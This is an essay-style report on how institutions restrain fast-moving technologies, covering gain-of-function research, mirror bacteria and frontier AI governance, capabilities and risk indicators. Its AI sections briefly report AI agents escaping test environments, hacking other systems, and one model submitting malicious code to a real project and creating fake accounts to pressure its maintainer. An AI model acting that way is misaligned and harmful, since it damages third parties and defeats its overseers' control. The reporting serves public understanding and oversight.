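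American policy has changed repeatedly. The government stopped funding some gain-of-function research in 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, and resumed in 2017 with case-by-case review. The COVID-19 pandemic made the dispute bitter, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. A stricter review system was due to begin on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, in the same executive order that halted DNA screening.

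That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research likely to make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent board reviews borderline proposals. Purely computational work is mostly exempt. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

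Microbiologists object that the definitions are too broad. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would impede the country's response to future outbreaks and argued for spending on safer laboratories instead. The policy replaces fixed lists of pathogens with judgments about likely outcomes. This covers unfamiliar dangers but leaves scientists less sure of what is allowed, so much depends on how the board treats borderline cases.

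As in 1976, the government is using its grants to restrain biologists. But companies and foundations now fund a great deal of biology, whereas hardly anyone besides the government paid for the work in 1976. The policy encourages institutions without federal money to follow it but doesn't require them to. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation.

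### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to build mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost only one form of each. Proteins are built from left-handed units and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

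Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. The scientists warned in *Science* and in an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages that it might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread uncontrollably through ecosystems. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they are safe.

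The warning was persuasive partly because some of its signatories were giving up their own project. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* recounts that Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life. The signatories also included recipients of a $3 million grant to work towards mirror cells. The group estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

Sceptics can point out that the whole case is inference. Asimov Press notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the report. A mirror bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients, and British government advisers have suggested that its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24 News. These doubts make a catastrophe less certain, but they are not a very good reason to do the experiment.

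A more practical worry is that restrictions could spread to useful chemistry. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which makes them promising as drugs, and they can't reproduce. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* states that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. Some techniques that would lead to a mirror cell are also used in research on ordinary synthetic cells.

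Scientists have since discussed the problem at conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have defended gain-of-function research for years, concluded in June 2026 that mirror organisms fail their test for acceptable experiments. A month later the US government's new research policy classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which bars federal money for it. The policy came 19 months after the warning and probably years before anyone could create a mirror organism. In Nazaretyan's theory, societies learn restraint from crises, but this restraint came in response to a crisis that had only been described in a technical report.

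Restraint required little sacrifice, however, because nobody was making money from mirror bacteria and chemists can produce mirror molecules without them. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a RAND strategy, warns that this could change if someone disbelieves the danger or thinks a mirror organism would make a controllable weapon. It recommends that the United States work openly with China and other scientific powers now, because containment might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds. So far the American ban covers only federally funded research, and no treaty mentions mirror life by name.

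## Frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Biologists could easily give up mirror bacteria because nobody was selling them. Frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at any given time, is much harder to hold back because its developers already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from it, and because it is useful enough that a rule slowing it down could also do real harm.

### What the models can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "time horizon" as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer an hour, its horizon is one hour, however fast the model itself works.

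GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had a horizon of four minutes (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

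The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. Companies train their models heavily on such tasks because an automatic check immediately shows whether an attempt succeeded. Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models borderline rather than clearly inadequate.

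Real jobs are also messier than test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. Naam is right that nobody should expect a model to finish a 27-hour job. But OpenAI's success rate on those tasks was only 23 per cent in March, so the data from real work also show rapid growth, from a lower starting point.

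The clearest evidence of a dangerous capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat one of the easier networks, which contained a planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with $429 for the model's predecessor.

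AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the models start further inside it than intended. So the result doesn't show that a model can break into a company with an alert security team. But many companies have no such team, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the newest models may be able to compromise some British business networks on their own.

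Only a handful of companies can train a model this good, but a capable attacker only needs access to one. The developer can monitor its customers and train the model to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for an earlier model. If each trick had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who could try eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company noticed and closed the account.

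None of this supervision applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of their safeguards. AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on a set of narrow cyber tasks. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. The number of actors with those abilities could then rise quickly, even if the leading companies kept all their promises.

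### Four kinds of restraint

Companies face one strong law, one set of promises to the White House, their own safety policies and some loose understandings between governments.

| | Does it bind? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and loss of market access |
| White House accord | No | Auditors the companies hire, and their own boards | Nothing specified |
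| Company safety frameworks | Mostly self-imposed | The company, sometimes with invited outsiders | Reputation, and possible fines in California |
| US–China understandings | No | Nobody | Nothing specified |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. It might accept the fine if it expects to earn far more by staying ahead of its rivals, so the power to keep a model out of the European market is probably the stronger threat.

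The Commission plans to use these powers to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Act is the strongest law on frontier AI, but according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argue that it exempts research and so does not cover the tests in which these accidents happened.

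The United States has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the first set, which seven companies made in July 2023. The Biden administration said it would also pursue legislation. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a new voluntary accord with President Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 promises, did not sign it.

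The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when an independent committee of each board should also have met to review compliance. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that missing a deadline carries no penalty. The companies choose and pay these auditors, as they do their financial auditors. But the law requires financial audits, and professional standards govern how auditors conduct them, while the accord's auditors have no comparable rulebook yet.

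In a safety framework, a company states which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do before it reaches them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached that point, and it let METR spend 11 weeks checking. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by METR's best estimate, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October as a year earlier. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

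On a strict reading, AI alone has therefore not quite doubled the pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the same evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. METR's access was unusually good, but Anthropic still decides what the public can read and whether the threshold applies. A 2025 California law gives large developers' published frameworks some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own.

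American and Chinese leaders have said more about AI than they have put in writing. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said he and Xi agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China's government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Axios says that in September the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. This may prove more useful because, like the nuclear hotline, it requires neither side to give up anything.

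### Money and rivalry

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning money at a combined rate of $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Forecasters with excellent records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

Much of the money for data centres is borrowed, and interest is due whether or not a model is ready. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England warned that share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect. A long pause in AI development would therefore hurt many people outside the industry, including savers whose pension funds own the shares.

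The companies also have very narrow leads over one another. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that all appeared around the time Anthropic first sold shares to the public. In the race model described earlier, a team with such a narrow lead can exercise very little caution without falling behind.

Governments add to the pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a worldwide slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Trump answered that the United States could not let China take the lead. The three executives' companies kept releasing models, as one would expect if they wanted to slow down only if everyone else did.

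### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to hold back a product is a classic example because customers get less for their money. Customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses. But companies may act alike without agreeing to, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. Competitors are also generally free to lobby together for a new law. If the subscribers have only a series of public statements in favour of slowing down, their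 claim looks weak.

A private deal to slow down would be much harder to defend, even if it were well-intentioned. In the 1970s a society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay a model for safety would have to show why that ruling didn't apply to them.

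Even a weak lawsuit may lead a cautious company lawyer to advise researchers not to discuss timing with their counterparts elsewhere. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver. This is true of sharing test methods but less clearly true of agreeing on limits. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

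The experts' caution makes sense, because an exemption could protect a cartel. Four leading companies could agree to release models less often, keep prices high and describe the arrangement as a safety measure. Guidance from the Justice Department is less risky but gives companies less protection, because the department can say whether it would challenge a proposed plan but its answer does not stop customers from suing. A limit set by law would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same rule have not made a deal with each other. CFC makers worked under such limits after 1987, when governments ordered the cuts.

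### Accidents and pauses

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts on two simulated networks. AISI had left internet access on, and Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. The company also put 77 per cent more staff time into safety and alignment in September than in January.

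These pauses were real sacrifices for OpenAI because they left expensive computers idle, but they were short. The September pause lasted 11 days, about a tenth of the time METR's horizon takes to double, and OpenAI still had a new leading model on sale in November. The company also had selfish reasons to stop, since a model that escapes and hacks a stranger's computers can lead to lawsuits and investigations.

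On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more ambitious proposal, that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the proposed measure of ability is perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. Better models have lower scores, and a score of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

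Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity was a poor measure. Much of what makes models capable comes from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan's objection is convincing, but the exchange is encouraging because two competitors published figures they could have kept secret. To go further, they would have to agree on a limit, which is the kind of agreement the subscribers' lawsuit challenges.

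Secrecy has been easier to arrange. In early December the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, after their models had found weaknesses in it. In a joint statement on 5 December the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. The White House says the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

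Restricting access is a sensible way to gain time to replace the weak systems. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Amazon, Apple, Google and others have joined the two companies in urging a rapid switch. But the restriction probably won't work for long, because a rival's model may find the same weaknesses within months. Leo Szilard tried to keep chain-reaction research secret in 1939 and failed because one other laboratory published. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

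Companies have so far kept up voluntary restraint under competition when it was brief or gave rivals little advantage. No leading company has paused development of its best models for several months while its competitors continued, so nobody knows whether a company would keep restraining itself if that meant falling behind. The debts and narrow leads suggest that it would not, unless a law restrained all the companies at once.

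### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Software security is one of the few areas where both sides of the gap have been measured. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that software makers and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

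Repairs have not kept up with the software flaws that AI finds. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent of the total were therefore marked as fixed. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because maintainers have had little time to repair recently reported flaws and may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger.

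Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded security flaws, much the same share as before, which suggests that little has changed. The number of recorded flaws, however, suggests that the gap between technology and the institutions that restrain it is widening fast.

The two figures differ because the ledger compares the speed of finding flaws with the speed of fixing them, which shows how far restraint lags behind capability, while the share exploited depends on what attackers choose to do. Long before 2026, attackers had more flaws than they could use. They were short of time, skilled people and profitable targets, and a longer list of flaws doesn't remove those limits. Also, only the finder and the maintainer know about most flaws in the ledger until someone publishes them.

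But even with a steady share, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled. At 1.4 per cent, attackers exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of the 2025 total, which was less than half as large. A company that leaves its software unrepaired faces more risk as the number of flaws grows. If each flaw has a 1.4 per cent chance of exploitation, independent of the others, the chance that attackers use at least one is 13 per cent with ten flaws and 76 per cent with a hundred.

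AI could also remove the limits on attackers. A criminal gang has to pick its targets carefully when breaking into a network takes weeks of a specialist's time, but not when it costs a few hundred dollars. Publishing a software patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to install patches within hours.

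How quickly software flaws are fixed depends heavily on money. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security. But many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who may receive hundreds of reports from an AI company and have to read every one. Companies that use AI to find flaws could narrow the gap by also paying for repairs.

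### Too slow or too early

People who think institutions are too slow can cite a mistake by AISI. Its specialists test these models for a living, but they expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten through a year in which two models beat it. In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had updated the International AI Safety Report after only nine months. At the time, the best models solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. By September 2026, according to Todd, the best models solved 94 per cent.

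The best argument for acting early is that a risk may already be too high by the time people understand it well. Karnofsky (2025) makes this argument in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, though he accepts that it is hard to regulate a risk that does not exist yet. This is Collingridge's dilemma with much less time to act. Legislators could wait for evidence about factory accidents because each accident was small, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

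Opponents of early rules have a better argument than Dickinson and Rinehart's general case for patience. A legislature that acts before it understands a technology has to guess what to measure, and one such guess about AI already looks doubtful. When EU legislators settled the AI Act in late 2023, they presumed that a model posed a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Bengio and colleagues found that the advances of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. A fixed threshold can burden a large but harmless model and miss a smaller, more dangerous one. Kaplan makes essentially the same complaint about perplexity.

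Strict early rules could also delay useful work, such as fixing software flaws. If Naam is right about how models perform on real jobs, legislators who rely on METR's chart may restrict abilities that don't yet exist. Dickinson's warning about hasty laws that protect large firms also applies here.

These are strong objections to fixing a technical limit in law, though less so when regulators can revise it, as the Commission can with the EU's threshold. They are much weaker objections to rules that require companies to report what their models can do, admit inspectors and disclose accidents. Such rules don't require regulators to guess the right measure in advance, and they produce the evidence that people who favour waiting say they need. OpenAI itself wants the law to make AI companies publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up its own development. Regulators will need those figures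 to set any sensible limit if progress continues, and the requirement will have been a small burden if it stalls.

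## Indicators that the gap is widening or closing

Figures from companies and inspectors are most useful when someone has decided in advance which ones matter and which values would be a bad sign. Otherwise each side in a dispute can pick the numbers that suit it. A good indicator can be read before any disaster happens, since a year without a disaster may just have been lucky. Capability, restraint and pressure to deploy are best measured separately, because their average could stay level while the danger grew.

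The eleven indicators below meet these conditions tolerably well. Many of the latest values are for AI, where capability is changing fastest.

| Indicator | Definition | Data source | Latest value | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: doubling time | Months for the best models' time horizon to double | Kinniment and colleagues | About 3.6 months | Mostly software tasks with checkable answers |
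| Capability: cost | Price of one successful attack in a test | AISI's simulated networks | $168, down from $429 | No defenders in the test |
| Capability: number of capable actors | People, groups or states able to cause a given harm | Intelligence estimates, model releases | Nine for nuclear weapons, unknown for AI | Nobody can count the users of a downloaded model |
| Restraint: lag | Time from the first credible warning to an enforced rule | Dated documents | At least 64 months for the EU's AI law | Depends on the starting date |
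| Restraint: coverage | Share of capable actors under binding rules | Treaties and statutes | No nuclear-armed state has a treaty limit on its arsenal | Joining is not obeying |
| Restraint: inspection | Checks, staff and budget | Inspectorates' reports | Over 3,000 nuclear checks a year, 210 chemical, no biological | Leaves out access |
| Restraint: time to correct a breach | From the start of a violation to its end | Inspectors and outside monitors | Six or seven years for illegal CFC-11 | Omits undetected breaches |
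| Restraint: backlog | Known dangers that nobody has fixed | Anthropic's ledger of software flaws | 4,866 reported, against 217 fixed | Grows when people search harder |
| Restraint: lapsed rules | Rules that expired or that governments repealed or postponed | Official journals | New START expired, EU rules on high-risk AI postponed | Counts large and small rules alike |
| Pressure: cost of waiting | What an actor gives up by holding back | Company surveys | 30% of a team's computing power to keep AI agents for three months | Hypothetical answers |
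| Pressure: mutual verification | Whether rivals can check each other's restraint | Treaties and audits | No nuclear arms inspections since 2020, partial audits for AI | Hard to score |

### Reading the capability figures

METR's doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons behind it. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours might really be as little as four or as much as 23. An error that makes every task look longer raises all the models' horizons together without changing the slope of the trend line, which determines the doubling time. The slope would change if METR had hired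 stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

The choice of tasks matters more. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the others. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. An observer should check whether the test has changed before concluding that progress has sped up.

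The horizon also poorly predicts what models can do at work. Naam calculates that they succeed 80 per cent of the time only on real research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI, while test scores imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Averages also hide large differences between kinds of task. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Testing the harmful task itself, as AISI does with its simulated networks, is a better way to judge danger.

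AISI's cost figure covers only computing. It leaves out the person needed to choose a target and the risk of arrest, just as the price of DNA leaves out most of the cost of making a virus. A fall from $429 to $168 matters mainly if the higher price was keeping attackers away, and it probably wasn't stopping most criminal gangs.

Capable actors are fairly easy to count when the technology needs large plants, as nuclear weapons do. For AI, a workable substitute for this count is the delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed one, which was about four months in AISI's comparison on cyber tasks. If the delay shrinks, the leading companies' safeguards protect the public for less time, even if those safeguards improve.

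### The lag ratio

A five-year lag is short for a technology that changes once in a generation and very long for one that doubles in ability every few months. Dividing one by the other allows for this:

lag ratio = lag / doubling time

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI law in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the law's rules on general-purpose models 64 months later, in August 2026. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would double about 18 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 260,000. At METR's earlier estimate of about seven months per doubling, it would double about nine times, growing by a factor of about 500.

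Neither rate fits the whole period, because progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures of ability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. These models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures that showed acceleration lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth, which allows five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived.

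Counting doublings from measured horizons gives a figure between the two. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, a 405-fold increase, or 8.7 doublings. Subtracting one doubling for the months after August leaves 7.7, and adding 3.3 for the 23 months before GPT-4, at the slower rate, brings the total to about 11. This estimate is also shaky, because the 27-hour figure comes from a harder set of tasks than the four-minute one, but it suggests that applying the latest rate to the whole period considerably exaggerates the lag.

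Production of the two main CFCs grew twentyfold between 1950 and 1974, doubling about every five and a half years. At that pace, it would have doubled 2.6 times in the 14 and a half years between the first warning and the Montreal Protocol's entry into force. The actual number of doublings was lower because boycotts and early bans slowed the growth.

The dates are as debatable as the doubling time. The 64 months start at the law's proposal, which came after the first warning, so they understate the full lag. But the Commission's first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during the negotiations, so the lag for them is shorter. Companies' duties under these rules began in 2025, a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Ending the count when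 those duties began would give 52 months, or about 14 doublings at the fast rate.

A deeper problem is that nobody knows how much one doubling matters. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no true scale whose steps are all equal, as the degrees on a thermometer are. A doubling from four seconds to eight probably endangers nobody, but one from eight hours to 16 might let a model finish an attack on its own. The ratio also leaves out how many people have the technology and how likely each is to misuse it, which are n and p in the risk models. The ratio is reasonable for comparing two laws on the same technology, or for asking whether a delay is becoming more harmful, but a ratio of 18 doesn't mean that AI is seven times as dangerous as CFCs were.

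### Inspectors and their budgets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. In 2023 its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to NEI Magazine, equivalent to 38 people on duty every day of the year.

The chemical inspectorate, the OPCW, does much less. According to *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (Indian delegation to the OPCW, 2025), it planned 210 industry inspections for 2026, down from the usual 241 a year before COVID-19, and expected to return to 241 in 2027. Roughly 5,000 chemical plants are open to inspection, so at 210 visits a year the average plant would be inspected about once every 24 years, although inspectors visit the riskier ones more often. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small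 support unit, which organises meetings and collects governments' reports. The staff and budget figures in this table are approximate values for the mid-2020s.

| | Nuclear (IAEA) | Chemical (OPCW) | Biological (support unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a year | Over 3,000 | 210 planned for 2026 | None |
| Staff | 2,500 in the whole agency | 500 | Four |
| Yearly budget | €160 million for inspection work | €80 million | $2 million |

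The numbers of nuclear and chemical checks are not strictly comparable, since a nuclear check can be a short visit and a chemical inspection may take days. Following each inspectorate over time is more informative. The OPCW's members have kept its budget to "zero nominal growth", which means the sum stays the same while prices rise. At 3 per cent inflation, a budget frozen for ten years loses about a quarter of its value. In its budget decision, the OPCW (2025) also encourages members to move all its core programmes gradually into the regular budget, so some evidently still rely on other money.

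A large staff of inspectors achieves little if governments keep them out, and an agency's budget and staff numbers don't show whether this is happening. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many sites that the June attacks had not damaged, but that Iran would have to cooperate more before full inspections could resume. The number of states with agreements can also mislead. The IAEA had agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, but for some states with little nuclear material it can no longer reach a conclusion, because their outdated agreements limit what it may check. A better indicator would count the states about which inspectors can reach a conclusion.

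AI has no international inspectorate. The nearest equivalent is the EU's AI Office, which can commission independent tests with access to a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The number of models the office has tested would be a better measure of restraint than the maximum fine.

### Breaches, backlogs and lapsed rules

The time to correct a breach includes the time to detect it and the time to resolve it once detected, and delays in each need different remedies. Scientists took about five years to detect and announce the illegal production of CFC-11, but emissions fell sharply within about a year of the announcement, so more monitoring stations would have helped most. In Iran, inspectors found traces of man-made uranium at three undeclared places they visited in 2019 and 2020, and in June 2025 the IAEA was still seeking an explanation.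 More sensors would hardly have helped there, because the obstacle was political.

The average time inspectors take to detect known breaches always looks too good, because it leaves out breaches that continue in secret. If an inspectorate's average falls from five years to one, it may have become quicker, or it may have stopped finding the difficult cases. Planting fake violations would give a fairer test. American regulators plan to do this by placing forbidden DNA orders to see whether suppliers catch them.

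Backlogs of unfixed flaws have the opposite bias, because they grow when people search harder. A company that starts using AI to look for flaws in its software may find thousands that were there all along, and knowing about them makes it safer. Comparing the rate of repair with the rate of discovery is more informative than looking at the total. If a team finds 100 serious flaws a month and fixes 110, the gap is closing even if 5,000 remain.

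Lapsed rules are easy to count but hard to interpret. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that a regulation postponing them took effect on 27 July. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products (Leaseurope, 2026). During these delays of 16 and 24 months, METR's horizon would double roughly four and seven times, though the horizon has little to do with whether a hiring program discriminates.

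Some lapses lead to improvement. The American rule on DNA screening stalled for 18 months, but its replacement was stricter. Anyone counting lapsed rules should therefore wait to see what replaces them, and give much more weight to a treaty on thousands of warheads than to a reporting deadline.

### The price of waiting

OpenAI has come unusually close to measuring the pressure to deploy AI by asking its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The trade was hypothetical, and the researchers may just enjoy using the tools. But a rise to 60 per cent in the same survey next year would be good evidence that the company would find it harder to stop deploying them.

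Their answers don't include what the company would lose to rivals. If models' horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that pauses for three months while its rivals continue will find their models' horizons about 1.8 times as long as when it paused. If all of them pause, none falls behind, so how much a company loses by waiting depends heavily on whether each can check that the others have stopped.

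It is difficult to inspect an AI company without helping its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it made redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This worry is legitimate, since rivals could copy methods they learned had worked. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. This indicator could be scored on four levels: no checking, self-reporting, an auditor with limited access, and an auditor whose evidence rivals accept. Frontier AI is somewhere between self-reporting and an auditor with limited access.

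### How the panel would have done in the past

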